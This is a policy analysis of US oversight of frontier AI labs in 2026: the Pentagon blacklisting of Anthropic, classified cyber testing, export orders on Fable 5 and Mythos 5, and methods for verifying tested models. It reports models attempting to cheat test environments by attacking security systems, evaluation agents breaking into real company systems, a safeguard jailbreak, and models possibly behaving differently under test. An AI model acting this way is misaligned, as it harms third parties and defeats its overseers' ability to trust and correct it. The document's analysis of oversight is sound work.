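The Pentagon's argument is a good reason not to buy Claude, or to keep it out of systems where a refusal could lead to deaths. It could also justify some restrictions on contractors, whose software might contain Claude. But it does not justify requiring a company that makes boots for the army to stop using Claude in its own offices, as Hegseth's announcement did.

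### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, which sent the company to two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
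| Ruling | Against the government, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the § 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors on 26 March. In August she ruled against the government on nearly every claim. She held that § 3252 concerns covert sabotage, such as malicious code, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had acted without giving the company a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

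The procedure was also poor. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his letters.

The appeals court was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation because it gave less weight to the likely financial harm to one company than to keeping judges out of wartime decisions about AI supply, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It upheld the designation in September (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and making operations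 fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and that weighing the risks was a job for the president and the secretary.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026).

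Differences in the wording of the two laws can explain some of the disagreement, but the courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive, even though he made both designations on the same day in the same dispute. Lin concluded that he was punishing speech, while the appeals court concluded that he was responding to a refused contract term. Lin had the stronger evidence on motive, since Hegseth and Trump had publicly denounced the company's ideology before anyone wrote a risk assessment. The appeals court's point about contract terms is also sound, because Amodei had argued for AI safety for years without losing any government work, and the designations came only after he refused the Pentagon's terms.

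Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain but block the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors. During the San Francisco case, the Justice Department said that the § 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

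On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress had explained which threats it meant. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

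### Banned and still in use

During the legal dispute, parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced that it would make a new model, Mythos, available for defending computer systems. Ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos.

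NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The agency was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament".

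Contractors got contradictory instructions. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest to remove Anthropic's products from their software for weapons and control systems by 1 September, 180 days after 5 March, or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month they heard that they could ignore the instruction for now. In October Toh and Mullins cited press reports that the military was using OpenAI's models more widely but still struggling to remove Claude from its most important systems.

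Lin's March order explains some of the delay. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* noted in April that the administration was reportedly obeying it and letting employees and contractors continue to use Claude. But the order did not cover the § 4713 designation, which remained in force throughout. NSA officials defended their exception by saying they needed the model, so dependence clearly mattered at least in that case.

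Lin treated the government's interest in Mythos as a sign that officials had never really feared sabotage, but dependence could also explain it. Britain kept buying from Huawei while calling it a high-risk vendor, because it had few other suppliers. Michael's email of 4 March is harder to explain this way. If he believed Anthropic might secretly tamper with its models, better contract language would not have protected anyone.

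The Pentagon seems to have depended on Anthropic more for some tasks than for others. An official said the military had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, so it could probably switch quickly for general office work. A targeting or intelligence system that engineers have built and tested around one model takes longer to change. The NSA evidently saw no adequate substitute for Mythos for finding software flaws.

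In most of the earlier cases, governments spared firms they needed. In Anthropic's case, the government announced a very severe penalty and then made exceptions where the penalty hurt the government itself, much as the Air Force had waived Boeing's suspension for certain launches. Even so, more than 100 of Anthropic's business customers told the company they were worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

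### The terms other labs accepted

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX.

These companies may have kept some safeguards of their own. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" when they made an earlier deal in February. Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just won the work his company was losing. Toh and Mullins write that the newer deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models.

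A contract that allows any lawful use protects people only as well as the law does. It rules out surveillance that a statute clearly forbids, but Amodei objected that existing law did not account for what AI could do. For instance, an agency might be free to collect many separate facts about a person because analysts could never have combined them for everyone in the country. With a capable model, the agency could combine them, and the contract would not prevent it.

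### The October Senate bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed using military contracts to learn more about the labs. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the rules. According to Vincent, companies would have to:

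- disclose their security practices and who has access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves;
- report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering them;
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding that the problem is material;
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate and complete.

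Worrying behaviour would include a model evading its safeguards or acting without instructions. The reports would give the Pentagon regular information on problems that labs might otherwise not disclose. But the accompanying security guidance would be voluntary, and the companies would write the reports themselves. Britain learned how unsafe Huawei's software was because security-cleared engineers, paid by Huawei but guided by GCHQ, examined the code.

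A lab that the Pentagon excludes as too dangerous to use might have no contract large enough to meet the $100 million threshold, so the government could lose oversight of a company it said it distrusted.

### Can a buyer that wants wider use regulate safety?

The US Navy used its contracts to make submarines safer because its own sailors would drown if the welds failed. The Pentagon has similar reasons to want AI models that follow orders and that spies cannot steal, and the Senate bill relies on those reasons. The Pentagon's interests in autonomous weapons are more mixed. An unreliable weapon might kill American troops, but a working one could give them an advantage, and a military in a hurry may accept more risk than an outside regulator would.

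The harm from surveillance falls on the people being watched, while agreeing to limits would cost the Pentagon a capability. The Pentagon therefore has little reason to write such limits into its contracts, and in 2026 it used its buying power to remove them. Eight companies accepted its terms after seeing what happened to the one that refused. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, warned that the appeals ruling left contractors less certain about what could count as a supply chain risk. A lab that wants military work now has a good reason not to propose safety restrictions.

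Letting the supplier set the limits is not a good alternative. Anthropic could not check whether the military was obeying its rules, and its only real remedy was to stop supplying new models. Its competitors were free to offer looser terms.

Congress could do better than either. Because the Pentagon's contracts allow only lawful uses, a statute against mass surveillance with AI would apply to every supplier's model, including any the Pentagon buys later. Someone would still have to check what the military does with those models on classified networks, and the bill requires reports from the companies, not the Pentagon.

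## Classified testing and export orders for frontier AI models

The Pentagon's contract terms applied only to labs that sold to the military. To test AI models more generally, the government relied on a small Commerce Department unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and on labs that volunteered to work with it. In June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA a leading role in assessing the strongest models. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export order, and the company switched off its two newest models worldwide.

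### Testing by agreement

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI would let it test their models before release. It had also renegotiated older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it planned to examine versions without the usual safeguards, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand*. With the safeguards on, a tester who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or its developer has trained it to refuse.

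The Commerce Department later removed the details of the May agreements from its website without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. Several federal officials had publicly questioned whether the government should have any access to unreleased models, because foreign spies might target that access.

CAISI also struggled to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House China committee, complained to the Commerce Secretary about both departures.

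CAISI has a mild form of the dual mandate that troubled the Atomic Energy Commission. The Department of Commerce says it should evaluate models and also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. But CAISI cannot license or punish anyone, so it makes fewer decisions in which promoting the industry could conflict with safety.

The Trump administration's attitude to testing changed in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that it was too good at finding security flaws to distribute more widely. The same month, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A year earlier, the administration had announced that it would rescind export controls on AI models'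 weights, which it said stifled innovation. Now it began to plan a review of models before their release.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to create a testing system. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI. The system has four steps:

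1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model counts as a *covered frontier model*.
2. A lab can ask the government whether a model it is developing passes the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting White House advisers and other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the lab can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the lab plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
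4. The lab and the government work together to choose which partners get early access, so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

If a lab wanted to give selected partners a model on 1 October and release it to the public on 1 November, the government's 30 days would start at the beginning of September, two months before the public release. Press reports often describe the 30 days as coming just before public release, which makes the process sound shorter than it might be.

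Every step is voluntary for the lab, and Trump's order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports, and these could have an effect similar to licensing.

The NSA has the expertise to judge hacking ability, but it also wants capable hacking tools for itself and was already testing whether Mythos could break into foreign networks. The US Navy likewise judges the dangers of the submarines it uses, but it suffers if one sinks, whereas a model that is dangerous to other people's computers may be useful to the NSA. Under the order, limits on use should apply to the models labs hand over, but the framework that would set those limits is secret.

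### Hacking ability and nothing else

The benchmark covers only the ability to break into computers, so a model that was mediocre at this would not reach the threshold even if it could help someone develop a biological weapon. The order also directs agencies to measure what a model can do, rather than how it behaves when nobody asks it to attack anything.

OpenAI's tests of two of its models illustrate the difference. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its Astra model was much better at hacking than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own product, and a model may behave differently outside a simulation. Still, a benchmark that measured only skill would have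 rated Astra as the more dangerous model and missed Sol's attempts to cheat.

OpenAI designed this test after agents running one of its hacking evaluations broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. Anthropic then disclosed three similar incidents. A review shortly before release might not have prevented break-ins during a lab's own testing. The order lets labs consult the government about models still in development, but the government's 30 days of access come near the end of development.

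### The order of 12 June

In early June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. Fable 5 was supposed to pass certain types of cybersecurity and biology questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic planned to offer Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected institutions.

Another American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The method reportedly gave access to the hacking skills that Anthropic had tried to block. Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

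At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an *is-informed letter*, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. Commerce had often sent such letters to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

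Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. It had done so by about midnight (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Its other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that the bypass was narrow, and that the same technique could get similar help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had no such restrictions. It also warned that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider". A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

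Later figures from OpenAI support that warning. In September it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI monitors for misuse, so the actual risk could be much lower. But a government that withdrew every model with a known bypass would probably leave very few on the market. It would be better to judge each bypass by how much harm it allows, but the government has not published its evidence on that.

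On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5. The exemption let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use the model again, and it covered their foreign employees as well as Anthropic's. The letter granting it did not mention any change for Fable 5 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would fall into the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks.

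Anthropic promised to let the government test future frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's security concerns. It also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Ten days before the temporary ban, the executive order had described early access as voluntary, but the government obtained it through the ban.

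### Was using the model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about exports that could help foreign military intelligence. Lawyers raised three main objections to using them in this way.

Earlier rules had dealt with a model's weights, but Mayer Brown's lawyers thought this was the first time the Commerce Department had treated the model itself as controlled technology.

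A more serious objection was that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send questions over the internet to Anthropic's computers, which run the model and send back answers. Export law treats the release of technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export if the user did not receive the technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

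The government could reply that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the argument weak because export rules do not treat ordinary software this way. Giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program.

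The last objection was that the order was too broad. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown accepted that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gave the department some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but that is a stronger argument for barring certain users than for barring all foreign nationals.

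The order had a firmer basis for foreign employees with access to the weights, since giving them the weights probably releases technology. The objections to applying it to ordinary customers seem stronger than the government's likely answers.

No court had settled the matter before the government withdrew the order. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026) and Mayer Brown. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which left little for the court to cancel. Later governments could therefore try the same legal theory again, and a lab that received such a letter would still have to decide within hours whether to obey.

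### Stopping a champion for three weeks

Anthropic's quick obedience may not contradict the idea that governments cannot stop firms they depend on, because the government had little to lose from this order. Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days, and most users could go back to Opus 4.8 or switch to a competitor. The order blocked Anthropic's two best products but left the rest of the company running.

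A hosted AI model is also unusually easy to stop and restart. A shipyard that closes for a year may lose its welders to other employers, and France risked winter electricity shortages when it shut reactors in 2016. Anthropic could disable its models in an evening and restore them in a day, so the government could act before negotiating.

The order in which users regained access reflected the government's dependence on the models. Federal agencies and organisations that defend critical networks got Mythos 5 back first, while the general public waited for Fable 5.

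Anthropic had its own reasons not to go to court, as a lab with less to lose might have done. It had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and investors would not have welcomed a long dispute over whether its best models were legal.

The government could also tolerate the harm from the ban because it was short-lived or fell mostly on others. Foreign customers lost a service they had paid for. According to Kahn, Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, wrote on social media that the order would probably drive many Chinese-born researchers back to China and make investors doubt American labs. The harm would have grown if the ban had lasted. A year-long ban on all of Anthropic's models, or the same treatment for every lab with an imperfect safeguard, would be a much harder test of whether the government can do without them.

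### OpenAI's turn, and a framework few people have read

On 25 June the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" when he announced it. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July.

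Officials denied that they had cleared GPT 5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," one said in a statement to Axios, adding that the timing was entirely up to the companies (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). Ten days later, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report that the government now had to approve the lists of partners that received Anthropic's and OpenAI's cybersecurity models early. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and the White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

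The agencies met their 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework. Two days later the White House said the framework was final but did not release the document, the tests or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). On 4 August officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that people at the meeting discussed a draft. The framework may therefore have been less final than the White House suggested.

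Little is known about how the government has used the framework since. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In mid-October the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether participating labs can also share models with foreign governments.

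OpenAI's release of Astra would have been an obvious occasion to use the federal framework. The company rated Astra's hacking ability "Critical", the first time it had given a model that rating, and delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks. But it attributed the delay to its own safety rules and did not mention the framework. The NSA may have tested Astra privately. By early December, no one had publicly described a model going through the whole process.

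### Did officials silence the testing centre?

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. The instruction was a pause while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible, and Khanna later asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the reported block. Both letters relied on press reports, so they do not independently confirm the block.

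Any ban on publishing was incomplete, since in July CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna complained, however, that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was supposed to study under Trump's AI plan. The report of a pause is credible, but the Kimi K3 assessment does not show whether CAISI may still publish unflattering results about American models.

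### Arguments about secrecy and licensing

Governments have good reasons to classify some of the tests. A detailed benchmark could show attackers which techniques work, and it might include flaws nobody has fixed. A lab that knew the exact questions could also train its model to score just below the threshold. Labs may also be more willing to share unreleased models if they trust the government to keep quiet about them.

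These reasons do not justify keeping the whole framework secret. The government could publish who decides, how long a review takes, what officials may do with a model and how a lab can object, without revealing the test questions. America's nuclear regulator similarly publishes its rules but withholds the details of how plants are defended. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country "can’t have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

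Critics on both the left and the right also think the system is voluntary in name only. In June 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* called it an involuntary system of preapproval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest version of the argument: OpenAI had a clear reason to accept a "request" about GPT-5.6 after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market. The article also warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other.

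When officials made the request, they had just used a secret letter to stop a competitor's product, and OpenAI could not know whether it would receive one too. OpenAI faced no legal penalty for ignoring the request itself, and its general release came only 13 days after the limited one. But the arrangement was still close enough to licensing to need some of the usual protections, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. As Just Security noted, the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without authority from Congress.

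Some of the critics accept government control. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let presidents temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

Critics also complain that secrecy helps the largest labs. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. A large lab that knows the rules can schedule its testing early, while a small one may learn only at the end of development that the government expects to see its model.

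The advantage may be modest for now, because few small developers can build a model that would exceed a high threshold for hacking ability. The restrictions of June and July also applied to two of the largest labs. The framework poses a more basic problem for open-source developers, because anyone can copy a model's weights once they are published. These developers therefore cannot give the model to trusted partners first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. A voluntary agreement with American labs also would not have delayed the release of Kimi K3.

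### What Britain published

On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. Unlike the network that Mythos had beaten in April, Zero Energy had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

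Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model completed all 12 of its runs. That result is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which would still be very high. However, the conditions favoured the models. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start. The institute also disabled their cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get them to do.

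The institute disclosed these limitations along with the results, so outsiders could judge how much to worry. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the findings to urge organisations to reassess their defences. A hospital or bank could not act on a classified score unless the government shared it. The institute had also published results for Mythos and GPT-5.5 earlier in the year, so readers could see how quickly the models were improving.

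The British institute needs a lab's cooperation to test a model with its safeguards off. It is a research body within the government, not a regulator, and cannot block a release. GPT-6.2 Astra was already available to the public when the results appeared. If the institute had found the model too dangerous to sell, it could have warned ministers and the public, but OpenAI would still have decided whether to sell it unless another part of government had the power to intervene.

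## Which oversight tools could work in AI labs

Britain's AI Security Institute can test models but cannot stop a lab from selling them. Governments have had stronger tools for overseeing other firms they depended on. Cleared access, resident inspectors, a technical authority, state shares or vetoes, and a second supplier could all have counterparts in AI labs.

Researchers looking for precedents have often turned to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz accepts many of these differences but argues that the comparison can still supply useful concepts and warnings. If a nuclear policy would fail for AI, knowing why is still useful.

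Oversight tools from other industries are also hard to apply to AI labs. Submarine inspectors can check steel against a required strength, but there is no agreed standard for how safe an AI model must be. A lab may also change its model within weeks of a test, whereas steel stays much the same. Few people can judge the strongest models, and many of those people work for the labs. Government purchasing contracts cannot protect everyone a model might harm, because most of the labs' customers are outside government.

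The nuclear comparison works better for computers than for models. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that training the largest models takes huge, visible data centres. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies each, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A government therefore has a good chance of knowing who is training a frontier model. A finished model is much harder to track because it is a set of files that people can copy.

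### Cleared access to code and models

A security-cleared team in an AI lab would need the model's weights, its training records and the lab's own test results from the start, to avoid repeating Banbury's years of work on incomplete source code. The team would learn less from reading code than reviewers did at Banbury, because a model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which nobody can read as an engineer reads a program. The team would therefore have to test the model with and without its safeguards.

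Doing this on the lab's computers would be safer than taking a copy of the model away, because each extra copy would give spies another target. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had yet reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Labs may have improved since then.

The US government already has a classified way of testing models' hacking ability, under Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, so nobody outside has the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT's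 Lincoln Laboratory, are independent organisations that work mainly for one government sponsor. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the labs. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision.

The plan would make the assessors independent of the labs but not of the Pentagon, which pays the centres and also wants to use the models. Adding an assessor would also take time, and the government has a model for at most 30 days. But a second technical opinion would still be valuable if the centre could put its disagreement on record. The Pentagon had no one to give it such an opinion in 1981, when it took the technical parts of its AT&T study from AT&T.

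The Federation of American Scientists also wants the government's standards institute, NIST, to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. This would be easier than reforming the tests, because a list of qualifications need not reveal how to attack a computer.

### Does the customer get the tested model?

Suppose a cleared team tests a model in March and the lab releases it in April. The team's results are of little use to customers unless the lab is selling what the team tested. The team would have to check the model's weights, the *system instructions* the lab adds (text that the model receives before the customer's question), and safeguards such as programs that screen questions and answers.

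| Part | What the team needs to see | A harmless change that could break the match |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The tested file and the files on the lab's servers | Compressing the weights to cut costs |
| System instructions | Every version, and the rules for which customers get which | Describing a new feature |
| Safeguards | The screening programs, their settings, and the rules for sending questions to another model | Tightening a filter after a new attack |

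The team can check the weights with a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Altering even one weight would almost certainly change the string. The team records the hash in March and compares it in April with the hash of the file on the servers.

But labs often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. If a weight of 0.1237 becomes 0.12, the hash changes even though the model may behave almost identically. The team then has to run the lab's rounding program on the tested weights and check whether the result exactly matches the file on the servers. Banbury's engineers faced the same problem when they tried to rebuild Huawei's software. If the team cannot reproduce the file, it should test the rounded model directly.

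The team also has to choose the servers and calculate the hashes with its own program, because a dishonest lab could otherwise report the expected hash. If 1% of the servers ran a different version, a random check of 100 servers would miss it about 37% of the time, and a check of 300 would miss it about 5% of the time. Chips could instead sign a record of the software they load, but someone would need to check the chips for tampering, which is one of the inspections Belfield suggests.

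System instructions are plain text and easy to compare, as long as the team sees all the versions. Safeguards are harder to compare because a lab could change how they work without changing the programs. For example, it could raise the level of suspicion needed to block a request from 50% to 90%, or change which questions go to a weaker model. The team therefore needs the settings as well as the programs.

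Finally, the team can pose as ordinary customers. Suppose the tested version refused 90% of a large set of harmful requests, and the team sends 400 similar requests from anonymous accounts. It should get about 360 refusals, though the count would usually vary between 348 and 372 by chance. If it gets only 320, something has changed. A test of this size would not reveal a fall in the true refusal rate from 90% to 89%, or a change that affected only one customer or one rare phrase.

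If everything matches, the team knows that its March results apply to the April product, but not that the model is safe. The March tests may have missed a dangerous ability, or the model may have behaved better because it could tell that it was being tested. A match also does not cover stolen copies, copies that customers have adapted, or models that the lab keeps for itself. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered a model that the company used only internally and that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

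The match also lasts only until the lab changes something. If a full round of tests takes 30 days and new weights arrive every 21 days, the team will never finish testing a model before it is replaced. A workable rule would treat changes according to their risk. New weights would need new tests before release, while a new system instruction might need only a quick comparison and a short test. The lab could tighten a safeguard immediately and tell the team afterwards, but would need approval to loosen one. The US Navy has a similar rule for repairs to certified submarines.

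### Inspectors inside the lab

In October 2026, a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began work at Anthropic, in the nearest equivalent an AI lab has had to a nuclear plant's resident inspectors. Anthropic started giving the team employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their findings, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

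Preparing to share records with METR had already led Anthropic to an incident it had missed. In July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to send to METR, it found a set that the scan had overlooked, which revealed a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). METR did not find the fourth incident itself, but Anthropic might not have found it if it had not been gathering transcripts for an outside reviewer.

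The search also shows that inspectors in a lab, unlike those in a power station, will have to use AI to do their job. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Anthropic had Claude review. A person working full time would need about 77 years to read them all at one minute each. If inspectors use the lab's own model, they are relying on the product they are supposed to check, so they should have a different company's model and read a random sample of transcripts themselves.

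Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff.

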